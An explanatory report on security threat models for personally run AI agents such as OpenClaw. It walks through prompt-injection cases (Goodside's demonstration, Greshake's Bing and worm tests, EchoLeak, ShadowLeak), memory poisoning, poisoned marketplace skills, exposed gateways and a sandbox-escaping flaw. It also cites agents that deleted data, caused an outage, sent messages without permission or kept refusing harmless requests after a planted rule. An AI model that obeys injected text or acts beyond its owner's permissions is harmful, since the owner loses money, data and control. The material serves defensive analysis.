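# Security threat models for AI agents run by individuals and firms

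## What a user-operated agent can reach, and how a threat model describes it

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that let it take actions such as sending mail, running programs or buying things. A user-operated agent is one that a person or firm sets up, connects to its own accounts and runs under its own authority. Such agents spread quickly in 2026. Their mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's, since a false statement that would lead a chatbot to give a wrong answer may lead an agent to send money to the wrong account.

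Security specialists study user-operated agents by writing threat models. A threat model is a description of what needs protection, from whom, through which entry points, and with what consequences if protection fails. Published threat models for these agents conflict, sometimes about the same software, so owners who follow different models will spend their time and money differently.

### How text becomes action

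For example, a shop owner runs an agent on her laptop. It reads her mail and web pages, keeps her accounts and can pay invoices. She asks it from her phone to check whether the packaging supplier's invoice has come, and to pay it if the amount matches the order.

*Agent loop*, part of the documentation for OpenClaw, the best-known program of this kind, divides what happens next into stages. The program takes in her message and assembles a context, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, saved notes, the conversation so far and her request. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the model then writes either a reply or a structured request to use a particular tool with particular settings. The model cannot open the inbox itself, so the surrounding program, the runtime, intercepts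 the request, searches the inbox, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. On later passes the model may request the attachment, then the order record, then the payment. The run normally ends when the model writes a reply without requesting a tool. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an equivalent loop in that company's coding agent, so the design is not unique to OpenClaw.

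By the end of the run, the owner's request, the tool descriptions and the supplier's email are all in one continuous text, so the agent can mistake a stranger's email for an instruction.

The model keeps nothing between sessions. The agent's memory consists of ordinary text files on the owner's disk, and according to OpenClaw's documentation "there is no hidden state" beyond them. One file holds lasting facts and decisions, and the program loads it at the start of a session. An optional file holds the owner's preferences and relationships, and dated notes record each day's work. If the agent notes in October that a supplier has changed banks, it can pay the new account in November without anyone mentioning the change again, even if the note is false.

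The loop can also run without the owner present. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes a background process that wakes at intervals, reads files, browses the web and sends email while the owner sleeps. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, reports that OpenClaw's March 2026 version sets no default limit on the number of passes through the loop.

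### OpenClaw and its spread

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had founded a PDF software company, released the program in November 2025 as a weekend project. It became known as Clawdbot, a play on Claude, the Anthropic model it used. The early version ran on a Mac, received requests over WhatsApp and carried them out through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later. The OpenClaw release let owners choose among models. It also introduced skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability, and ClawHub, an open marketplace for them.

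Within four days the project had gained 60,000 stars on GitHub, where developers share code and star projects that interest them. On 3 March it overtook React, a web-programming library that had taken ten years to collect its 243,000 stars. Traffic from China then rose more than fourteenfold in a month, even as the Chinese government restricted the software's use in state agencies and banks. In late August, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) still ranked it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history.

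The organisation behind the software grew more slowly. Osawa and Drew, in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, found volunteers trying to keep up with the software's demands while deciding whether to turn a hacker project into something companies could rely on. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a non-profit foundation with the project's first full-time staff followed in July. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported that version 2.0, released on 30 August, changed the installation process, memory, skills, security and collaboration features.

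The number of people who use OpenClaw is harder to establish, because stars measure interest rather than use. The ASTELD paper cites figures from other sources for late April 2026: more than three million monthly users and more than 40,000 skills on ClawHub. In July, the foundation behind OpenClaw announced 4.5 million new "claws" every week, without explaining what that number counts. If each were a new person, OpenClaw would have gained about one and a half times as many users in a week as it had in all of April. The number more likely reflects downloads and repeated installations. The April figure is safer, though it is now more than seven months old.

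In its announcement, the foundation names large companies that sell or build on these agents but doesn't say how many ordinary firms give one access to their mail and accounts. NVIDIA distributes a version called NemoClaw with a protective runtime, and Cadence, Siemens, Synopsys and Dassault Systèmes are building engineering agents on it. Microsoft has announced Scout, an always-on agent for businesses that uses OpenClaw's technology and has its own identity and added controls.

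### What changes when the owner is in charge

One provider controls a conventional assistant's model, memory, tools, interface and security measures. An IBM article on OpenClaw contrasts this with a loose open-source layer that becomes powerful once it has full system access. The foundation's slogan for the change is "Your agent, your machine, your rules." Whoever installs the agent now makes the decisions that a company's security staff would otherwise make.

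Some of these decisions grant more access than they appear to. Cisco's *OpenClaw hype risk and my first impression* (2026) gives the example of connecting the agent to the Messages application on a personal laptop. To do so, the owner must give the terminal, the window through which programs run shell commands, access to every file on the disk, which the article compares to handing over a master key. The choice of machine matters in the same way. The ASTELD paper found that OpenClaw typically runs under the owner's everyday login, so the agent can open whatever the owner can, unless the owner sets up a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach.

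OpenClaw can show the owner a command and wait for her consent. In the ASTELD paper, Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment that most users chose to approve whole types of action automatically. According to the current documentation, commands on the host machine run without approval prompts by default for a single trusted operator, and the project regards this as a deliberate convenience, not a flaw. There is a case for this default, because an agent that stops at every step is of little use to someone who is asleep or serving customers. But it leaves the shop owner relying on limits that she set in advance, if she set any.

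### Boundaries, privileges and deputies

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted place to a more trusted one, so they should be checked there. The shop owner's agent has several. Mail crosses one as it enters the context, and a payment request crosses another on its way to the bank. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* recognises one boundary per gateway, the program that receives messages and controls the agent. Within that boundary, the project supports a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who can message an agent that has tools shares the authority its owner has delegated to it. If the shop owner lets a part-time assistant message her agent, the assistant can in effect pay invoices too, unless she restricts what the agent may do.

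Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. The shop owner's agent keeps its power to make payments while it reads a trade newsletter, a task that doesn't require it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the parts of such agents with those of an ordinary computer and finds protections missing at each point. Skills, for example, resemble installed applications, but they inherit the agent's full privileges when they load. Outgoing requests all use one shared set of credentials, whatever source prompted them. The paper likens these agents to early personal computers, which also gained rich functions before strong isolation and access control. Another difficulty may remain even with better engineering. The owner wants a general-purpose agent because she cannot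 list tomorrow's tasks today, and without that list it is hard to determine the minimum privileges the agent needs.

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority on their behalf. In the textbook case, a compiler on a shared computer has permission, which ordinary users lack, to write to the system's billing file. A user asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. An agent that pays a forged invoice is in the same position. The forger never learns the shop owner's bank password, and the payment reaches the bank from the owner's authorised software.

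Two threat models for OpenClaw classify the same incident differently because they draw different boundaries. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the core of the agent, the operating system, the hardware and the language model's parameters as trusted. It considers three attackers: one who can only place content where the agent will read it, one who tampers with add-ons, and a malicious user of a shared installation. OpenClaw's own threat model first covers who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and puts the model last, on the assumption that someone can manipulate it. The project therefore closes reports of injected text unless the text also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. Suppose a forged email leads the shop owner's agent to make a payment that its settings allow. Under *Taming OpenClaw*, this is a successful attack by the weakest of the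 three attackers. Under OpenClaw's policy, it is not a vulnerability in the software, because no control failed.

### Why the combination matters

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that the security problem comes from four properties that are "individually manageable but jointly destabilizing". These agents take in untrusted content, carry out tasks instead of only recommending actions, accept extensions, and often run with access to files, credentials and operating-system functions.

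The argument is easiest to test by removing the properties one at a time. If the shop owner's agent read only figures that she had typed herself, no outsider could plant a false instruction in what it read. If it drafted payments and left her to send them, she would have a chance to notice a strange account number. If it had no extensions, she could have someone examine the software just once. If it had no access to her bank or files, a deceived agent could do little worse than write a wrong sentence. With all four properties present, a bad instruction can travel from an email to a bank transfer with no person in between. The paper offers this as a design argument and does not claim to have validated it by experiment. Niu and colleagues similarly conclude from their comparison with computer systems that many of the most consequential failures arise from interactions between components, not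 from any one of them. Removing any of the four properties would also make the agent less useful.

### The shop owner's agent as a threat model

The shop owner could lose the money in her account, but her mailbox may be worth more to a thief because most of her other services will send a password reset there. Her customer records, account books, saved passwords and other files also need protection. So does her reputation with suppliers, who will assume that mail from her address comes from her. The agent's memory and settings need protection too, because anyone who changes them also changes how the agent acts later.

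The entry points are incoming mail and its attachments, web pages, the chat account she uses to give orders, skills and their updates, and the gateway's network connection. Any outside service she links through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, is also an entry point.

Harm could come from five directions:

1. A stranger writes text that the agent will read, in an email, an invoice or a web page, and never touches the laptop.
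2. The publisher of an add-on supplies a bookkeeping skill that does the books and also copies her customer list.
3. A network intruder finds the gateway open to the internet, or steals a key, and gives the agent orders directly. Nobody has to deceive the model.
4. The agent itself does the damage with no attacker present, for instance by deleting unpaid invoices after she asks it to clear out old ones.
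5. Other agents, or people who run agents with hostile intent, act on hers from outside. A supplier's agent might mislead it in a negotiation, or many agents might react to the same false report at once, and some of the losses could fall on people who never installed anything.

The four risk classes in the Defensible Design paper (prompt injection, harmful misoperation, extension supply-chain risk and deployment vulnerabilities) correspond roughly to the first four of these sources. The paper has no separate class for the fifth. Deng and colleagues do describe an agent that turned a routine diagnostic request into a system outage, but all three adversaries in their formal model are human. Few researchers would deny that any of the five sources exists, but they disagree about which matters most.

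## The view that the main danger is the text an agent reads

Many security researchers rank the first of these five sources, a stranger's text, above the others. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent serves the writer instead of its user. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, say this is widely considered the foremost security threat to AI agents.

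The argument for this ranking starts with how little the attacker needs. Most attacks on a computer depend on an earlier failure, such as an exposed gateway, a stolen password or a hostile program that someone installed. A person who writes to the agent needs none of these. The shop owner prints her email address on her receipts, and her agent reads whatever arrives there. Updating the laptop and choosing better passwords would not stop this attack, because it exploits the agent's ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, which is why she installed it.

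### One stream of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each call, the runtime assembles the context, which reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what should follow. Developers label passages as coming from the user or from a tool, put delimiters around outside text, and add warnings not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful practices that do not create a hard security boundary. The model follows the labels, delimiters and warnings only as far as its training has made that likely.

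The labels fail partly because models give more weight to style. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes that use a model's internal state to estimate which role it attributes to a passage. When injected text imitated a trusted role, the model represented it internally as that role, whatever its label. The degree of confusion, measured before the model produced any tokens, predicted whether an attack would succeed. An email that sounds like the shop owner can therefore have the same effect as a request from her, even though the runtime has labelled it as tool output.

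*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) states this problem as a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same conversion for trusted and untrusted text, so the word "pay" gets the same numbers in the owner's message as in a stranger's. Suppose an observer sees a representation inside the model and guesses whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted representations are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of representation have identical distributions and 1 when their distributions do not overlap. The error rate can therefore reach zero only if there is no overlap, and even a distance of 0.98 leaves an error rate of at least 1%.

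In the rest of the proof, Pant and colleagues argue that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on tool calls, and that finite training cannot cover the unlimited ways to write the same content. They conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection. But they prove overlap only for the raw embeddings and assume it deeper in the network, where a word's representation also reflects its surroundings. The theorem gives no failure rate, so it is compatible with one failure in ten attempts or one in ten billion. It also does not cover systems in which a separate program decides what the agent may do.

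The single stream is a design choice, and researchers are trying alternatives. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that rotates the embeddings of data to distinguish them from those of instructions. In *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), small models that received system instructions and user input in separate streams resisted injection better, without any training against attacks. Even complete separation would leave a gap because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, hostile data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions. For example, the account number on a forged invoice is only data, but the shop owner loses her money if the agent pays into that account.

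Giving a model tools increases the danger. A chatbot's user can still doubt a wrong answer, but an agent's runtime carries out the tool requests that the model writes. A request prompted by a stranger's email has the same form as one prompted by the owner.

### From a translation trick to the lethal trifecta

Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to the company's own account, *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) credits that report to Jon Cefalu and the first public demonstration, in September, to Riley Goodside. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage that contained an instruction to write something else, and the model followed that instruction.

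The software developer Simon Willison named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases, and hoped for a similar fix. Later that week, people on Twitter used the trick to make a recruitment company's automated account post threats. Willison was less hopeful by then, and wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023 he added a note to his first article saying that the fix he had hoped for looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models available then.

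In these early cases, the attacker typed the text directly into the system. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who never use the system but leave instructions where someone else's model will find them. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Instructions on the page, hidden from the user, led the assistant to coax out the user's real name and recommend fraudulent links. The researchers did not have to script the persuasion, because the model generated it once given the goal.

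They also built test applications with simulated mail, an address book and memory. In one, an incoming email made the assistant forward that email to the user's contacts, so the injection could spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. Instructions hidden in program code could influence a code-completion tool, but much less reliably inside larger programs. The test applications used prepared content and reached no real systems, so the tests showed that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work elsewhere.

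More than two years later, Willison (2025) reduced the problem to a rule that a non-specialist could apply. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to collect its owner's private data and send it to the stranger.

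Willison listed 17 products and features, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, in which researchers had found leaks of this kind. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which the data left, although the models could still be fooled. This kind of fix requires a vendor that controls the whole product. People who connect tools from several sources through MCP may recreate the combination without noticing, and Willison concluded that vendors can do nothing to protect them. GitHub's official MCP server provided the combination on its own, because it could read public comments that anyone may write, open private code and publish text.

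He also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user uses prompts to get a model to produce something forbidden. He argues that developers who confuse the two assume the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer and ignore the danger to their users.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form on a website, the site pastes it into its own command, and the database runs both. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer defines the command first and passes the visitor's text separately, so the database can never interpret the text as a command.

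The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an argument against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the analogy dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect the same kind of fix. He argues that a database engine executes instructions and stores data, so a program can enforce the difference, whereas a language model has no such distinction and only deals with the "next token". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the difference to SQL's formal grammar, which lets a parser separate commands from data. Natural language has no grammar that would allow this.

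David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as the compiler that overwrote the billing file, by making it check whose authority a request carries. He thinks nobody can fix a language model this way, so its owner should assume it will sometimes obey the wrong person. At worst, an attacker could then do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. He recommends using ordinary code to limit what the agent can do, and keeping records detailed enough to reveal an attack in progress. If a firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he advises that a language model may be the wrong tool.

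He also passes on a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

People who repeat his claim often leave out its limits. He writes that there is a "good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix, and he is describing current models. The history he recounts also gives some hope, since SQL injection is now rare on websites. But better defaults came only after about a decade of breaches, because most sites had built databases into their pages before anyone protected them. He fears that firms are now connecting language models to their systems before protecting them. Pant and colleagues instead compare prompt injection with the buffer overflow, in which data spills into memory that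 the computer treats as code. Engineers needed roughly three decades and several layers of defence to contain that flaw.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Teams and other office programs, and it can search the mail and files that an employee is allowed to open. Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months examining the product and found the weakness in January 2025.

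*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that began with one email to an employee of the target company. The attacker had no account at the company and no access to Copilot. The email contained no malware and resembled normal business correspondence. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. She only had to use Copilot in the ordinary way, for instance by asking about a project. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the instructions in the email, and produced an answer that caused the employee's own software to send that material out automatically. The attack got past a detector for injected instructions and two controls on outgoing links and images.

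According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the discoverers' own account, an attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and the names of users and organisations. Copilot's default settings left most customers at risk. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

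Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April, found related problems in May, and then deployed a full fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said the fix took unusually long, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of weakness to them (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). He attributed the underlying flaw to agents handling trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

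Microsoft reported that EchoLeak affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but the people who did this were researchers testing the system. The case is strong evidence that the attack could work against a carefully defended product, but it doesn't show that any customer lost data. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak of the same type in Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. The earlier attack required the user to click a link, and EchoLeak did not.

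A related weakness, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data leaked from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer or company network might not have detected it. This weakness also came to light through a report, with no known victims, and OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025.

Copilot could not send email on its own, so an administrator reviewing its list of tools might have concluded that it had no way to send data out. The shop owner's agent can send email and pay people. She also has no equivalent of Microsoft's server-side repair, because no single company supplies or tests her combination of model, skills and accounts.

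### Injected text that stays in memory

An injection can outlast the document that carried it. Greshake and colleagues gave one of their test applications a simple store for notes, and a hostile instruction led the model to save part of the injected text there. After the researchers reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the previous conversation. The model then read the note and came under the attacker's influence again.

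The same kind of attack has since worked on real products. Deng and colleagues planted an invented rule in the long-term memory of an OpenClaw agent, and the agent kept refusing a harmless kind of request in later sessions. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary-looking document led Microsoft 365 Copilot to store a malicious instruction. Copilot completed the summary the user had asked for, and saved the instruction only after the user answered a routine follow-up question. The stored instruction then influenced other conversations.

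Researchers call this memory poisoning, and it is hard to undo because the saved note doesn't show where its text came from. The text arrives in an untrusted email or document, but once the agent saves it in its own records, the system treats it as trusted guidance. The false note about a supplier's new bank account could get into the shop owner's files this way. Even if she deleted the email the same day, the agent would still act on the note weeks later, when there would be no hostile email for a filter to catch. She could correct the note in the agent's memory files, but only if she thought to look there.

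### When the same sentence is and is not an attack

Hostile text is harder to filter because it can't be recognised by its wording alone. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with a sentence asking the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user has asked for a summary, the sentence is part of the content, and an agent that sends the report has followed an injected instruction. If the user has told the agent to do whatever the document asks, sending the report is part of the task.

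Invoices raise this problem every day, since each one is a request for payment. The shop owner's agent should not pay them when she asks for a summary of the week's mail, but it should when she asks it to settle what she owes, provided the account on each invoice belongs to the supplier.

For this reason Chang and colleagues classify an injection together with the user's task and the system that receives it. Their scheme has nine dimensions:

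- Three describe the instruction itself: whether it arrives in one piece or several, whether a person could understand it without decoding, and whether it waits for some condition.
- Three compare it with the user's task: whether it concerns the same topic, whether it changes the agent's choice of actions or only their content, and whether it lets the original task succeed.
- Three depend on the system: whether the system trusts the source, whether the user can see the text, and whether the attack aims to change what the agent retains.

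Each dimension affects which protections can work. Checking that the agent used only the expected tools would miss an expected payment to the wrong account, and checking that the owner got her summary would miss a copy sent elsewhere. Restrictions on untrusted sources do not stop attacks through a source that the system trusts. One of the six published attacks in the paper came through a tampered copy of a legitimate skill that the user had installed. In another, the hostile text was disguised as an ordinary bug report on GitHub, and the agent published private information while making the fix its user had requested.

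### What the shop owner would give up

Willison advises people who assemble their own agents to avoid the full trifecta. The shop owner's agent has all three capabilities, and she could remove any one of them.

Without private data, the agent would lose access to her mailbox, order records and customer list. It could still compare packaging prices on the web, and little data would be at risk from a hostile page. But it could no longer check an invoice against an order, which is the job she gave it.

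Removing untrusted content would limit the agent to figures she had typed in and records she had made herself. It could not read the web or her incoming mail. An exception for known suppliers would bring back some of the risk, because a thief may have taken over a supplier's mailbox, and a genuine supplier may forward a document from someone else.

The remaining option is to remove the agent's ability to send data out. The agent could then read, sort, reconcile and draft, while she sent the messages herself. She would probably miss this ability least during the day and most at night, when nobody would be there to send them. It is also the hardest capability to remove completely. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image or by offering a link for the user to click, so blocking outgoing messages is not enough. Even fetching a web page sends a request to someone else's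 computer, and that request can carry information.

The trifecta is a rule about stolen data, but she could also lose money. To steal money with a forged invoice, an attacker needs the agent to read the invoice and be able to make payments, but no secret has to leave the laptop. The rule that David C passes on does cover this case. A supplier is not allowed to make payments from her account, so an agent that had just read the supplier's invoice would not be allowed to either, and she would have to approve the payment herself.

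### Whether all reading agents are equally exposed

Critics, including Chang and colleagues within the field, object that this view treats all agents that read outside text as equally at risk. An email assistant that receives messages from strangers and keeps a long-term memory faces very different injections from a program that summarises one document and then stops. The summariser cannot suffer memory poisoning because it has no memory, and if it also has no tools, the worst it can produce is a false summary. An owner cannot work out from a general warning about prompt injection which of these risks apply to her agent.

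Willison and David C can answer part of this. The trifecta sorts agents by what they can do, and the NCSC argues that the damage depends on the tools an agent can use. But neither distinguishes among agents that have all three capabilities. One shop may let its agent answer a public inbox all day and issue refunds automatically, while another has its agent read mail from five suppliers and its owner confirm each payment. Both agents have the trifecta, but far more people can attack the first, and there are far fewer chances for anyone to notice.

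Incident data also challenge the ranking of injected text as the main danger. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of incidents involving agents and rebuilt many of the incidents offline. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In the rebuilt versions, the cases without an attacker caused more harm than the prompt injections for all five models tested. Filters that look for injected instructions would not have caught the cases without an attacker, because those cases contained no injected instructions.

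People who consider injection the main danger can reply that such a collection depends on what victims notice and report. An owner notices a deleted database almost at once, but in an EchoLeak attack the employee would have received an answer to her question and seen no sign that data had left the company. Public incident reports may therefore undercount injection, though no one can tell from them by how much.

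## The view that the main danger is ordinary security failure

An intruder who finds an agent's control panel open to the internet can type instructions into it directly instead of hiding them in an email. Many security specialists therefore worry less about injected text than about older faults: programs with more access than they need, services open to anyone, passwords in unprotected files, and unchecked software. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* states, "The immediate risk is not autonomy, but access and exposed infrastructure". Cosgrove (2026) makes the same claim in the title of *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*.

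SecurityScorecard's argument is plausible, though the company sells security assessments and so has a commercial reason to rank exposure first. An intruder who compromises an agent with access to email, cloud services and files can reach all of them. Jeremy Turner, who leads the company's threat research, compares installing an agent to hiring somebody and giving them whatever data is on the system.

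There is also some evidence of which methods attackers choose. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, quotes researchers who set up a decoy gateway. The first probes arrived within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more sophisticated ones ignored the model and attacked the gateway itself. One decoy can't show how common each method is, but breaking in through the gateway doesn't depend on how the model responds.

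If this view is right, owners can draw on decades of security practice. SecurityScorecard recommends isolating the agent, restricting its permissions, separating its network from others, and requiring a second step at login. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told 404 Media that better permissions, sandboxes and auditing could keep a break-in from becoming a catastrophe, though he expects there will still be a tradeoff between capability and risk.

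### What owners and developers report

The most detailed evidence on the faults themselves comes from a study at York University in Toronto, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026). The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts about OpenClaw, published on 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026, and 358 issues with a security label from the project's GitHub pages. Two language models sorted the Reddit posts, and both flagged 1,218 of them. The researchers read all of these and kept 162 that described a concrete security concern. They kept 180 of the GitHub issues.

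The researchers then matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of fault that make software insecure. A report with evidence of several faults could receive several labels. They found 521 instances of weakness in 59 classes, which they sorted into eight groups.

| Group | Instances | Share | Typical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | An open control panel, a weak login, or an agent that goes beyond its permissions |
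| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files that turn up in answers or on dashboards |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside content that changes what the agent or its software does |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | A skill or other add-on that runs unsafe code |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Passwords and keys without adequate protection |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | A service that accepts connections it should refuse |
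| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | A loop that uses up money or computing time |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approvals |

Access problems are about twice as common as injection problems in this collection. The gap between access problems and prompt injection is probably wider, because the injection group also includes conventional failures to check input, which account for most of the injection reports on GitHub.

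Akhond and colleagues caution that a label means only that a report contains evidence of a type of weakness. They did not test whether anyone could exploit it. Some reports describe things that happened, such as an agent that sent messages on Discord and Instagram without its owner's permission. Others are warnings, including the one that gave the paper its title, in which a Reddit user describes what a malicious email could do.

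The percentages also depend on how many weaknesses people list in each report. Each GitHub issue produced about one weakness and each Reddit post about two, so Reddit supplied 329 of the 521 instances. A post that listed an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted passwords and poor logging counts for more in the table than a report of a single severe break-in. The collection also leaves out failures that nobody noticed or that firms kept private.

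A separate count of security advisories also supports this view. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), by Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, covers 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. Only 11, or 2.3%, concerned the agent's context, where injected text takes effect. Another 28 concerned the distribution of plugins and skills. But the count omits cases that involve injected text alone, because OpenClaw's policy is to close such reports. The paper treats the context as more important than its share of advisories suggests, because manipulation there happens above the level at which the runtime enforces its rules.

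### MITRE's four cases

MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the weakness catalogue, also keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In a report dated 9 February, MITRE (2026) examined four OpenClaw cases from the previous two weeks, all carried out by security researchers.

In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of control panels open to the public internet. He could read the credentials for connected services, and he gained full control of the container the agent ran in by giving the agent orders through its chat window. In another case, researchers uploaded a poisoned skill to the ClawHub marketplace and exploited flaws in the marketplace to make the skill look trustworthy. The skill recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. A third demonstration used prompt injection from a web page to turn an agent into a lasting, remotely controlled foothold on its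 owner's machine.

The remaining case is a flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-25253. An owner who clicked on one malicious link could lose control of her computer within milliseconds. Without having to deceive the language model, the attacker could change the agent's settings, switch off its requests for confirmation, escape the sandbox and run commands on the machine itself. The attack could also reach a gateway running on the owner's computer, so she could be at risk even if she had never opened it to the internet.

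People who think agents mostly need ordinary care can point to this flaw, because an ordinary update fixed it. According to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a review in a community repository that generally defends the project, version 2026.1.29 already contained the fix when the flaw became widely known. Owners who installed updates promptly were safe from it. The agent made a successful attack more valuable, since the attacker also gained the agent's access to mail, files and accounts.

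MITRE itself does not conclude that the problem is ordinary. It lists seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw, although it adds that all of them had already been demonstrated or used elsewhere. It also suggests that attackers may do the most damage by abusing an agent's trust, settings and autonomy, and not only by exploiting flaws in its code. Bad configuration is an old problem, but misplaced trust in an autonomous program is harder to cover with a checklist.

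### How many agents are open to the internet

Counts of exposed installations are the best-known evidence for the ordinary-failure view, and they differ by a factor of six. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives the lowest widely quoted figure. Cruz, of the security-ratings company Bitsight, published another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) both report counts by SecurityScorecard. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) returned to Censys data at the end of March.

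| Date in 2026 | Installations | Source | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Control pages with one of the program's two earlier names in the title |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Cruz | Every distinct installation that daily scans of the default port found |
| 9 February | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine | Installations that SecurityScorecard recognised by icons, certificates and domain names |
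| 12 February | More than 135,000 | Constantinescu | SecurityScorecard's count after further scanning |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Installations that answered current Censys scans |

The counts differ partly because they were taken on different dates. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, so a count taken a few days later would have been higher regardless of the method.

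Scanners also look for different things. Censys searched for page titles containing "Moltbot" or "clawdbot". That search would have missed installations under the name OpenClaw, the first of which Bitsight had seen the day before. Bitsight checked only the program's default port, a numbered entry point for network connections, so it missed anyone who had chosen another. CyberDesserts warns that counts from two methods run on the same day can differ by a factor of 1,000.

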